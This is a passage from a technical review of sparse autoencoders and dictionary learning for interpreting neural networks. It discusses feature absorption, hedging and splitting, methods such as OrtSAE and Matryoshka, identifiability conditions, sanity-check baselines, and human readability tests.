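Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise similar dictionary elements instead of correlated activations. They want to prevent two errors. In feature absorption, a broad unit falls silent where a narrower one fires. For example, a unit for words that start with E might fire on all of them except "elephant", which has its own unit. In feature composition, a single unit represents a combination such as "red square" in place of separate units for "red" and "square". In both cases, one element contains part of another, so the two point in similar directions. For $m$ units, the penalty is

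$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\,\cos(\phi_i, \phi_j)\Big)^2$$

For each unit, the penalty takes the cosine with the most similar other unit and squares it, then averages the results across units. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 units would be slow, so Korznikov and colleagues randomly divide the units into eight groups at each step and compare only within groups. Because the penalty uses only each unit's largest cosine, it doesn't discourage the opposed pairs that dense variables produce, whose cosines are close to −1.

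They trained the autoencoders on 500 million tokens of web text. In the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 70 active units, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with BatchTopK. In one example, a BatchTopK unit that fired only on "Queen" was close to the sum of two OrtSAE units, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. The table gives results for a later layer and includes Matryoshka, an alternative method that trains nested dictionaries.

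| Layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 70 active units | Variance explained | Mean cosine with nearest element | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

OrtSAE loses little reconstruction accuracy, but some of its gains are partly a result of how they are measured. Korznikov and colleagues measure composition by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary elements and checking how well a few of its units reconstruct each element. Nearly perpendicular elements are hard to build from shared parts, whatever they represent. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by the average cosine similarity between each element and its nearest neighbor, which is almost exactly what OrtSAE is trained to reduce.

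The claim of "9% more distinct features" means that 9% of OrtSAE's units have no counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary with a cosine of 0.2 or more, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's units have none in OrtSAE. The dictionaries therefore differ, but the test doesn't show whether the additional units are meaningful, because random directions would also pass it. Among 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the mean cosine with the nearest neighbour would be about 0.09, not far below OrtSAE's 0.112.

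The fall in absorption is better evidence, because it depends on whether units fire on the right words. But Matryoshka has much less absorption than OrtSAE even though its elements overlap more, so making elements dissimilar can't be the whole solution. Automated interpretation scores were about the same for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE, which suggests that these scores barely reflect the gaps that absorption leaves.

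The penalty can also separate elements that ought to be similar. Suppose a network represents two features in directions 60 degrees apart. If the dictionary has two perpendicular elements placed symmetrically around those directions, each feature, present alone at a strength of 1, activates its own unit at 0.97 and the other feature's unit at 0.26. *C²R* (2026) argues against applying the same penalty everywhere. Its method acts on the activations instead, with a strength that depends on how similar the two elements in a pair are. Combining it with OrtSAE gave further improvements.

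### Dogs and Labradors

Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "dog" by a direction of length 1, and whatever distinguishes Labradors from other dogs by a perpendicular direction of length 1. A Labrador produces the sum of the two, which has length $\sqrt2$. With a unit for each direction, the code needs two activations of 1, so its L1 norm is 2. If the second unit's direction instead points along the sum, a single activation of 1.41 reconstructs the Labrador equally well, and the L1 norm drops to 1.41. The "dog" unit then doesn't fire on Labradors but still fires on all other dogs.

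Because the causes are nested, this saving does not make reconstruction less accurate. The Labrador direction never occurs without the dog direction, so the dictionary does not need a separate element for it. Leashes, however, sometimes appear without dogs, so a dictionary with only a "dog" unit and a combined "dog and leash" unit could not reconstruct those pictures accurately.

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of pictures and Labradors in 3%. The two dictionaries then compare as follows.

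| | Separate units | Absorbing unit |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm on a Labrador | 2 | 1.41 |
| Units active on a Labrador | 2 | 1 |
| Share of dogs that activate the "dog" unit | 100% | 70% |
| Correlation between activations | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Cosine between dictionary elements | 0 | 0.71 |

Absorption makes the activations almost uncorrelated and the dictionary elements much more similar. A rule like Földiák's, which discourages units from being active together, would therefore encourage absorption, while OrtSAE's penalty opposes it. "Decorrelate the units" could mean reducing either the correlation between activations or the similarity between dictionary elements. Someone who labels the "dog" unit from its strongest examples would see only dogs, with or without absorption. With absorption, the label misleads only when the reader treats the unit's inactivity as evidence that there is no dog.

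Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for this in the published Gemma Scope autoencoders, using the first letters of words because the correct answers are easy to check. As *Tree SAE* describes the test, they found the direction in the language model's activity that represents a letter, identified the units that best detect that letter, and counted the cases in which those units failed. For example, a unit for words starting with S may not fire on "short". Wider and sparser autoencoders showed more absorption, so using a larger dictionary does not solve the problem.

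They also measured feature splitting, in which a concept that has one unit in a small autoencoder has several in a larger one. They trained a classifier on the best unit for a letter, then added the next-best unit and checked whether the classifier's score improved. The score rose markedly for L, a sign of splitting, but hardly changed for N. Splitting doesn't have to mislead readers if each narrow unit is labelled accurately. Absorption is more troublesome because the broad unit still seems to cover the whole concept but has gaps that can't be guessed from its label.

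Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe an error in the other direction. If an autoencoder has too few units to represent all the features, and the features are correlated, each unit takes in part of the features that have no unit. Suppose the dictionary has a dog unit but no leash unit, and the dog unit fires at a strength of 1 whenever a dog is present. With a constant offset, the amount of the leash direction that minimises the squared error is

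$$P(\text{leash} \mid \text{dog}) - P(\text{leash} \mid \text{no dog}) = \tfrac{8}{10} - \tfrac{2}{90} \approx 0.78$$

The element becomes mostly "dog" plus a good deal of "leash". The amount of "leash" would be zero if dogs and leashes were uncorrelated, and negative if they occurred together less often than by chance, as in the French poetry unit that partly represented the absence of Harry Potter.

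Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrower dictionaries, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in wider ones. Researchers therefore cannot avoid both just by choosing the right number of units.

### Which related causes can keep separate units

Dorrell asks which pairs of units can exist together in an optimal dictionary. He derives a condition that applies whenever no small change to the code would improve the L1 objective. For two units that are sometimes off together, it comes down to

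$$\max_{\text{inputs with } a_i = 0} \frac{a_j}{\operatorname{mean}(a_j)} \;\geq\; 1 - \cos(\phi_i, \phi_j)$$

and the same with the units exchanged. The left side is the largest activation that unit $j$ reaches while unit $i$ is off, relative to $j$'s average over all inputs. A pair passes easily if each unit still covers its full range while the other is off. If the elements are perpendicular, it is enough that unit $j$ once exceeds its own average, and that average is low because the unit is usually inactive.

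Dogs and leashes pass this test despite their correlation of 0.78, because each sometimes appears without the other. Dogs and Labradors fail, although their correlation is only 0.53. A Labrador unit is never active while an accurate dog unit is off, so the left side is zero, and the condition can hold only if the two elements are identical. Absorption fixes this by turning the dog unit into a unit for dogs other than Labradors, and splitting fixes it by giving each breed its own unit. Both replace the nested categories with mutually exclusive ones, which Dorrell shows pass the test when their elements are perpendicular and some inputs belong to none of the categories.

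The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a dictionary that is too small may still mix dogs with leashes. It also describes an ideal sparse code, whereas an SAE's one-pass encoder imposes further limits. Dorrell therefore tested it on an SAE for GPT-2 small, trained on web text. He found no violations in 14 million ordered pairs drawn from the 3,700 units active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none in 77 million pairs when he included less active units.

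This result matches the theory impressively, but it is doubtful evidence that the dictionary is good. A dictionary with accurate units for both dogs and Labradors would fail the test. Either GPT-2's features are not nested or, as the theory predicts, training removed the nesting. The test is also lenient, since it can be enough for the narrow unit to be active without the broad one on a single token. The result therefore rules out strictly nested pairs but not almost nested ones.

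Dorrell showed that the condition can fail when the same SAE is used on data it was not trained on. He found 146 violating pairs in layer 4 and 22 in layer 6, but none in layers 7 and 9, which are next to the training layer. He also found none on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In English text, one unit responds to foreign words such as "résumé". In French text, it fires so widely that it is active whenever a grammatical unit for words like "as" is, although the two rarely fire together in English. A label learned from one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another. Dorrell suggests using the condition to check that a dictionary still fits its data, since the check takes little compute.

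Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, had found a similar rule for networks whose activations cannot be negative and that keep squared activity and weights small. Take two uncorrelated variables that each range from −1 to 1. A unit for one of them needs an offset of 1 to stay above zero, while a unit for their sum needs an offset of 2 if both are ever at −1 together. The mixed unit's offset adds $2^2 = 4$ to the activity penalty, compared with $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ for two separate units, so separate units are better. If the sum never falls below −1, the mixed unit needs an offset of only 1, which adds less to the penalty than two separate units do.

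Whether extreme values occur together thus determines whether the best code has separate or mixed units. In one dataset, removing a single extreme data point changed the best code from separate to mixed units. On artificial data, their condition predicted which codes would separate the variables, whereas a standard measure of statistical dependence did not. They also trained a nonlinear network to output which of nine regions of an image contained a bright pixel and where in the region it was. Removing the extreme combinations of region and position mixed the units much more than adding correlations that left those combinations in place, even when both changes created the same amount of dependence.

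These results suggest that a practical remedy for correlated causes is to collect inputs in which one cause appears without the other. A few pictures of leashes without dogs may separate the units better than a penalty on their correlation. With nested causes, such as Labrador and dog, no input can contain the narrower cause without the broader one.

### How far splitting can go

Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that an L1 penalty may lead units to represent common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Dorrell's limiting case is the extreme form of this, in which a very large dictionary gives every input its own element.

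The optimum doesn't always need that many units. Inputs that lie in the same direction from the constant offset can share one, and inputs very close to the offset need none. When Dorrell used 30 units on data arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. But few inputs in a language model's activity are likely to lie on exactly the same line, so the objective itself doesn't determine where splitting should stop.

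Real dictionaries are a long way from this limit. OrtSAE, for example, had 65,536 units for 500 million tokens, or about one unit for every 7,600 tokens. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that in two large embedding models, SAEs of increasing size recovered a growing set of stable features, including features at each level of a hierarchy. This is evidence that increasing the size does not always just rearrange the units. But stability over the sizes tested does not show that the features would survive in a much wider dictionary, or that the broad features fire on every case they should.

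### Dictionaries for nested causes

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective so that broad units have to work without narrow ones. They arranged the units in nested dictionaries. The smallest contains only the first units, and each larger dictionary adds more. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input by itself, and training minimises the sum of their errors.

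If the smallest dictionary contains a dog unit but no Labrador unit, then with the length-1 directions used above, its squared error on a Labrador is 2 when the dog unit is silent and 1 when it fires. Absorption would still reduce activation somewhat in the full dictionary, but the larger error in the smallest dictionary discourages it. This probably explains why Matryoshka's absorption rate in the table is only 0.015.

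The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka autoencoder is also narrow, which produces hedging. If three dogs in ten are Labradors, the best dog element for the first level includes 0.3 of the Labrador direction. This reduces the mean squared error per dog from 0.30 to 0.21, but the unit now adds a little "Labrador" to every poodle. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso propose adjusting the weight of each level's error to balance hedging against absorption. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a Matryoshka autoencoder takes about 50% more computation to train, and it explained less of the variance than BatchTopK or OrtSAE in their tests. However, it did best when they switched off a few units to remove misleading associations, such as between gender and profession.

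*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a similar idea with a penalty on overlap. Its top-level units are trained to reconstruct the input as well as they can on their own, and the penalty pushes each one's encoder weights to be perpendicular to the others' dictionary elements. This is meant to prevent several top-level units for "dog" while still allowing narrower units underneath. The matching-pursuit autoencoder of *From Flat to Hierarchical* needs no such penalty. Its subtraction step makes what it adds later perpendicular to the last element's contribution, and elements at the same level can still overlap. Both approaches fit the dog-and-Labrador case better than requiring all elements to be dissimilar, but they assume that the features form a hierarchy.

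### Causes that persist in time or space

Causes can also be related across inputs. A story about a dog is usually still about the dog a few words later, and a patch of grass usually lies next to more grass. The standard objective does not capture these relations because it adds up a separate loss for each input. Shuffling the words of a text, along with their codes, would leave the total unchanged.

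Lubana and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to assuming that the codes of different tokens are independent, which is a poor assumption for language. Their alternative divides a language model's activity at each token into a part predictable from the preceding context and a part that is new. They found that this method separated slow-changing from fast-changing information and identified boundaries between events, while standard SAEs did poorly on these tasks. The drawback is that the meaning of the predictable part can't be read off the current word alone, because it depends on earlier tokens.

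Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues do something similar for images with Spatial-SAE, which first estimates what a patch shares with its neighbours, without using that patch, and then encodes the local part that remains. Training encourages neighbouring patches to have similar shared parts and different local parts. A unit for grass should then be active on every patch of a lawn.

Spatial-SAE recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings, but the rate varied across the four kinds of autoencoder tested. It did better in every comparison with top-k and BatchTopK, 98.7% of those with JumpReLU and 85.7% of those with a plain rectifier. It reconstructed the data better in every comparison with JumpReLU and worse in all the others. The data did not come from exactly the model that Spatial-SAE assumes, but the test still favoured it because the data contained smooth regions and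 local details, and Spatial-SAE is designed for both.

On activity from the image model DINOv2, the top-k version's score for detecting labelled classes rose from 57.5 to 65.4, where 100 would match a classifier trained directly on the labels. Reconstruction worsened most for fine detail. The share of variance explained was 0.11 lower than the standard autoencoder's for patterns that change slowly across the image, and 0.37 lower for those that change quickly. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because most of their labelled concepts cover whole regions. It would be less acceptable for finding units that represent small objects or boundaries.

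Neither kind of prior solves the problem of dogs and Labradors. Both help a unit stay active while its cause persists. But when a Labrador fills twenty neighbouring patches, the code can still reduce total activation by leaving the dog unit inactive in all twenty, even though each patch shows a dog, and the result would look spatially coherent.

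## Checking that the units come from the data and not from the method

The training objective creates the errors of absorption and hedging, and the units they produce can look sensible. Before labelling a unit, a researcher therefore needs some reason to think that the data determined it, rather than the objective, the random starting point or the chosen dictionary size.

### When only one sparse code fits the data

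Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which the data determine the dictionary. They assume that each input is a sparse sum, $y = Aa$, where $A$ is a dictionary of $m$ elements and at most $k$ of the activations in $a$ are nonzero. Under their conditions, any dictionary of $m$ elements that also reproduces every input exactly with at most $k$ active units is the same as $A$, apart from the order and scale of its elements. No method can recover the order or scale, because renumbering the units, or doubling an element while halving its activations, produces the same inputs with the same number of active units.

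The main condition is that two different codes with at most $k$ active units never produce the same input. The elements A, B and C from the LCA example violate it for $k = 2$, since A at 0.8 and C at 0.6 add up to B. They satisfy it for $k = 1$, because no two of them lie on the same line.

The proof for $k = 1$ is short. We take one input along each element of $A$. The other dictionary has to reproduce each input with a single element, so it must have an element along the same line. No element can do this for two inputs, because no two elements of $A$ share a line. Both dictionaries have $m$ elements, so they match one to one. For larger $k$, Hillar and Sommer compare the spaces spanned by groups of $k$ elements, which takes much more work.

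The inputs also need enough dimensions. A randomly drawn dictionary meets the main condition with probability 1 if the number of input dimensions is at least a constant times $k \log(m/k)$. O'Neill and colleagues cite this bound from compressed sensing, and Hillar and Sommer apply it to the harder problem in which the dictionary is also unknown.

There must also be enough data. Having $k+1$ random inputs for every possible set of $k$ active units is sufficient. For 100 units with five active, that is about 450 million inputs, and for 3,200 units with 20 active it is about $10^{53}$. Algorithms often succeed with far less, so these numbers are of little use in deciding how much data to collect. But the data must still contain varied combinations of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate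 them without further assumptions.

Uniqueness also explains an odd result that Hillar and Sommer describe. Researchers compressed patches of natural images to half their size by mixing the pixels at random, then ran sparse coding on the compressed patches. The dictionary elements looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated each unit's activations with the original patches, they recovered the familiar edges. The units were the same as usual, and the compression had only scrambled their elements. A unit whose element looks meaningless may therefore still be a good one, and the inputs that activate it are a better guide than the element's appearance.

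Trained autoencoders break several of these assumptions. They don't reconstruct their inputs exactly. The theorem compares dictionaries of equal size, and nobody knows the right size for a language model. The theorem also applies only after an algorithm has found an exact sparse code, and doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

The network must also represent its features as directions that add up. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) support this expectation with results showing that networks trained for classification recover the underlying variables up to a linear mixing, which sparse coding could then undo. But in the 2025 version of the argument, Klindt and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the two steps, because the classification result assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there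 are variables, and a network in superposition has fewer.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses a simplified autoencoder with no constant offsets, no L1 penalty and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. It proves that this autoencoder fully recovers the features if almost no input contains more than one feature and no two feature directions have a positive overlap. Otherwise, the recovered activations can shrink or vanish. In one example, three features point in evenly spaced directions in two dimensions, like the three colours in two neurons, and are present at strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. With its optimal weights, the autoencoder recovers these strengths as 0.3, 0 and 0.

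No method could have avoided all of this loss. Equal amounts of the three features cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same input as the original strengths, and an ideal sparse coder would return them because they are sparser. The remaining loss, from 0.4, 0.2 and 0 down to 0.3, 0 and 0, is the amortisation gap. A better encoder can close this gap but cannot recover information that is missing from the network's activity.

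### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), whose group also developed OrtSAE, tested recovery on a larger scale in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated inputs from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of units and the correct L0. They then matched each true feature to the dictionary element with the highest cosine similarity. A similarity above 0.8 is far better than chance, since the best match in a random dictionary of this size would typically be about 0.34.

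When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found three of 3,200. A top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on the number of active units for each input, which leaves fewer other solutions for training to find.

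Top-k's success also shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other methods failed for some other reason. But the test is harder than it looks. The inputs had 100 dimensions, and the compressed-sensing bound for 20 active features out of 3,200, with the constant left out, is about 101. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B with 160 active units out of 73,728, for which the same formula gives about 980 dimensions. The model's activity has 2,304. Nobody knows whether the real features are about as numerous and as sparse as the autoencoder's units, but if they are, Gemma's activity exceeds the bound by a wider margin than the artificial data did. However, real features are correlated, unlike the independent features in the artificial data.

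In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four methods now explained 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features, and the other three methods recovered 7 to 9%. The recovered features were nearly always the most common ones.

The low percentages partly reflect how unevenly the features occurred. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Top-k therefore mainly missed features that hardly ever appeared. This is still a problem for a researcher looking for a rare feature, because leaving it out of the dictionary would barely change the reconstruction error.

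Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four methods on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated. The average similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.64 for top-k with 20 active units and 0.83 with 100. The other methods scored between 0.31 and 0.50, although they explained 77 to 89% of the variance. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct the data well from elements that don't match the true features, if it has enough of them to combine.

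### Autoencoders with random parts

For a real language model, there is no list of true features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could not learn certain parts:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary elements are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the encoder and the offsets.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The elements start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
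- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights are random and fixed, so each unit responds to a random direction in the model's activity. Training adjusts only the unit's threshold and its dictionary element.

They tested these on several measures. The sparse-probing score here is the accuracy of the single unit that best detects a labelled concept, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the activations for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The table shows results for BatchTopK in the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active units.

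| | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the comparison as a near-tie. Their baselines reach 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline comes this close on every measure.

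A partly frozen autoencoder still learns a good deal, and how much this matters depends on the measure. Automated interpretation and probing depend on when a unit fires, which the encoder determines. Both frozen-decoder versions train their encoders freely, so their units can learn to detect real concepts even if their elements point in arbitrary directions. Only the frozen-encoder version fixes what a unit responds to, and it does much worse on interpretation. About 30% of its units scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. That is a surprising number of readable units for random directions, but the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

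The soft-frozen decoder also leaves its elements room to move toward features. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. An element made of 0.8 of its starting direction and 0.6 of a feature direction has length 1, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, and it satisfies the constraint. Its similarity to the feature is 0.6, compared with about 0.09 for the best match among 73,728 random directions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen element has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but a unit may not need to be that close to be useful.

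Tightening the constraint to 0.95 lowered probing only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Even then, an element could have a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature. With the decoder fully frozen, editing fell to 0.55, so the directions the autoencoder learns do seem to matter for editing.

Some of the other editing results are inconclusive. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen version on Llama scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance. A near-tie around 0.5 means that neither autoencoder could edit the model.

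The statistics also support training more strongly than the summary suggests. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times and compared the fully trained autoencoders with frozen ones in 30 cases. The fully trained ones were significantly better at probing in 21 cases and at editing in 20. With only three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the other cases is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

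The baselines still expose a serious weakness in how researchers evaluate dictionaries. An autoencoder can score well on these measures even when its elements are mostly random, partly because the tests search so many units. Probing picks the best of tens of thousands of units, and editing trains a mask to find a set of units that together produce the change. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a typical unit's element matches a feature. This matters more for steering the model by adding one element to its activity than for detecting a concept. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

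### Different starting points and different sizes

If the data determined the dictionary, training twice from different random weights would give the same units in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the units were shared across runs when they trained autoencoders with 131,000 units on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. They also found that units differed between runs for several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of autoencoder.

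One possible cause is that training barely moves many of the elements. Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most elements were still close to their random starting directions, and 86% at the end. If an autoencoder can achieve most of its reconstruction with elements that have barely moved, different starting directions will leave it with different elements.

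Top-k autoencoders depended more on the starting point than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. This is hard to reconcile with the results on artificial data, where only top-k recovered the features, because two top-k dictionaries that had each found 99.9% of the true features would agree almost completely. The activity of real language models must therefore differ from the artificial data in some important way, and the method that performs best on artificial data may not be the most reliable in practice. Korznikov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, because frozen top-k autoencoders also remained competitive on Gemma.

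A unit that appears in only one run isn't necessarily an artefact. If the model has a million features and each dictionary has room for 131,000, two runs could find different but equally real features. Paulo and Belrose cautiously conclude that the units are a useful way to break up the model's activity but not a complete list of the features it uses.

The size of the dictionary also affects the units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find a complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They inserted units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching, and found that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary elements of the first, and found that elements from a large autoencoder often broke down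 into combinations of units found in a smaller one.

This is strong evidence that no dictionary size is privileged, but weaker evidence about which units are basic. The second autoencoder has the same biases as the first, so the parts it finds could also be products of the method. In a large dictionary, the element for "Labrador" may contain the "dog" direction because of absorption, and splitting it would then be correct. But the second autoencoder might also split an element that the network uses as a whole. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for different methods or choosing the size that suits the task.

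Feature splitting can also mislead researchers about the language model. In an example that Dorrell discusses, a small autoencoder has one unit for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one has only narrower units, such as one for digits in base64. The objective would split the category whether or not the model has a general notion of base64, so the lack of a general unit in the larger autoencoder is not evidence that the model lacks the notion.

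### Random networks

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network under study instead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they fitted autoencoders to transformers (the type of network behind language models) whose weights were random rather than learned from text. Automated measures of interpretability did not distinguish the resulting units from those of trained models.

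Units found in a network with random weights can still be meaningful, because the text the network processes is structured. Different words produce different activity, and the same word tends to produce similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a unit for a particular word or group of words. Such a unit has a good label and a real cause in the text. But a readable unit is not enough to support a claim about what a model learned in training, because an untrained network might have given one just as readable.

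### Edges from many learning rules

Vision researchers faced a similar problem after 1996. The match between Olshausen and Field's edge-like elements and simple cells looked like strong support for sparse coding. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed that much simpler rules produce them as well. A single neuron with weights $w$ receives an image patch $x$ and changes its weights by

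$$\Delta w \propto x\, f(w^\top x)$$

where $f$ is a nonlinear function and the length of $w$ stays fixed. Sparse coding with one unit reduces to a rule of this form, and so do independent component analysis and several models of how connections between neurons change.

Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on whitened natural images. Seven produced localised, oriented edges, and reversing the sign of those seven produced random-looking patterns. The other three were a linear function and two symmetric ones. The edges come from the images, because roughly half of all nonlinear functions lead to weights with the sharply peaked, heavy-tailed responses that Field had measured for edge filters on natural scenes. A single neuron can learn such a filter without competitors, an overcomplete dictionary or sparse activity. In a larger network, competition makes the neurons learn different edges.

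Edge-like filters appear under many different learning rules. This weakens the case for sparse coding as a theory of the brain, since rival theories produce the same filters. It also means that the filters very probably come from natural images and not from one particular algorithm. The units of sparse autoencoders have not shown comparable robustness, since many of them change when only the random starting weights do.

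Even for edges, agreement between methods is limited evidence that the units come from the data. All the successful rules favour responses with occasional large values, so they could share a bias. Using the same prepared data may also explain part of the agreement, because preparation affects what a network learns. When Brito and Gerstner used images that were only partly whitened, a network of four neurons learned broad patterns like principal components, and localised edges appeared only in networks of 50 or more neurons.

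### What to run before labelling units

A sensible first test is to run the method on artificial data that match the real problem in dimensions, dictionary size, sparsity and how unevenly often the features occur. If the method can't recover features that the researcher put there, there is little reason to trust the units it finds in a real network. Success on this test is weaker evidence than failure, as top-k's record shows.

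On the real network, the researcher should train the same autoencoder from at least three random starting points and note which units recur. Two units should count as the same only if they have similar dictionary elements and fire on the same inputs, because a soft-frozen autoencoder can learn sensible firing patterns with largely random elements. The units that recur are the best to label first. Training one smaller and one larger dictionary shows which of them remain when the size changes and which split or merge.

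Any score meant to show that the units are meaningful needs a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data with the same settings, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. In their tests, a version with nearly random elements got an interpretation score of 0.88, so a score that high doesn't by itself show that the units are meaningful. If the claim is about what the model learned, the researcher should also fit an autoencoder to a copy of the model with random weights and check whether similar units appear.

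These checks require nine training runs: three starting points, two other sizes, three frozen versions and one random network. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' runs took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so all nine would take between four and five days on similar hardware, or longer if the larger dictionary is much wider.

These comparisons won't catch an error that occurs in every run. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the starting weights, so a "dog" unit that doesn't activate for Labradors could appear in all three runs. To find such gaps, the researcher has to take labelled examples of the whole concept, as in the test on the first letters of words, and check the ones that don't activate the unit.

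## Testing whether people can say what a unit stands for

A unit that appears in every training run may still mean nothing to a person. In tests of readability, someone sees items that strongly activate a unit, forms an idea of what they have in common, and uses that idea to predict something about other items. The tests differ in who makes the prediction, which items are shown, and how easy the wrong answers are to rule out.

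### Finding the word that doesn't belong

In a word-intrusion test, people see the words that most activate a unit, mixed with one that does not belong, and try to pick out the intruder. The test began in research on topic models, which sort documents by subject. In 2012 Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied it to non-negative sparse embeddings, which are word vectors made by factorising a table of how often words occur together. In their experiment, a sparse code scored 92% and a dense one 46%.

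Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used the test to compare dense word vectors with two sparse alternatives. They started from GloVe and word2vec, two standard sets of 300-dimensional vectors. Their own method, SPINE, is an autoencoder that recodes each word with 1,000 units whose activations lie between 0 and 1. The other, Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors (SPOWV), is sparse coding with an L1 penalty and non-negative activations, also with 1,000 units.

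In each question, people tried to pick out an intruder shown with a unit's top four words. The intruder ranked in the bottom half for that unit but in the top tenth for another, so people could not spot it merely because no unit represented it strongly. Three online workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The researchers tested 300 units from each sparse code and ran similar tests on the original vectors. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

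| Starting vectors | Original (dense) | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

People did little better than chance with the dense vectors. If people always find the intruder for a readable unit and guess for the rest, 60 to 70% of SPINE's units are readable, compared with 4 to 8% of the dense dimensions.

SPOWV is also sparse and non-negative, so its low scores count against the view that these properties make units readable. But part of the gap between SPOWV and SPINE may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise an automatic measure of coherence that correlates with human judgement, but ran SPOWV with the settings its developers recommended, which those developers had chosen for a word-similarity task.

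The type of penalty also seems to matter. When Subramanian and colleagues used an L1 penalty in their autoencoder, automatically measured coherence was lower at the same reconstruction error. SPINE's penalties limit each unit's average activity and push each activation towards 0 or 1. An L1 penalty, however, is the same whether two units are each active for half the words or one is active for all of them and the other for none, so it controls population sparseness but not lifetime sparseness.

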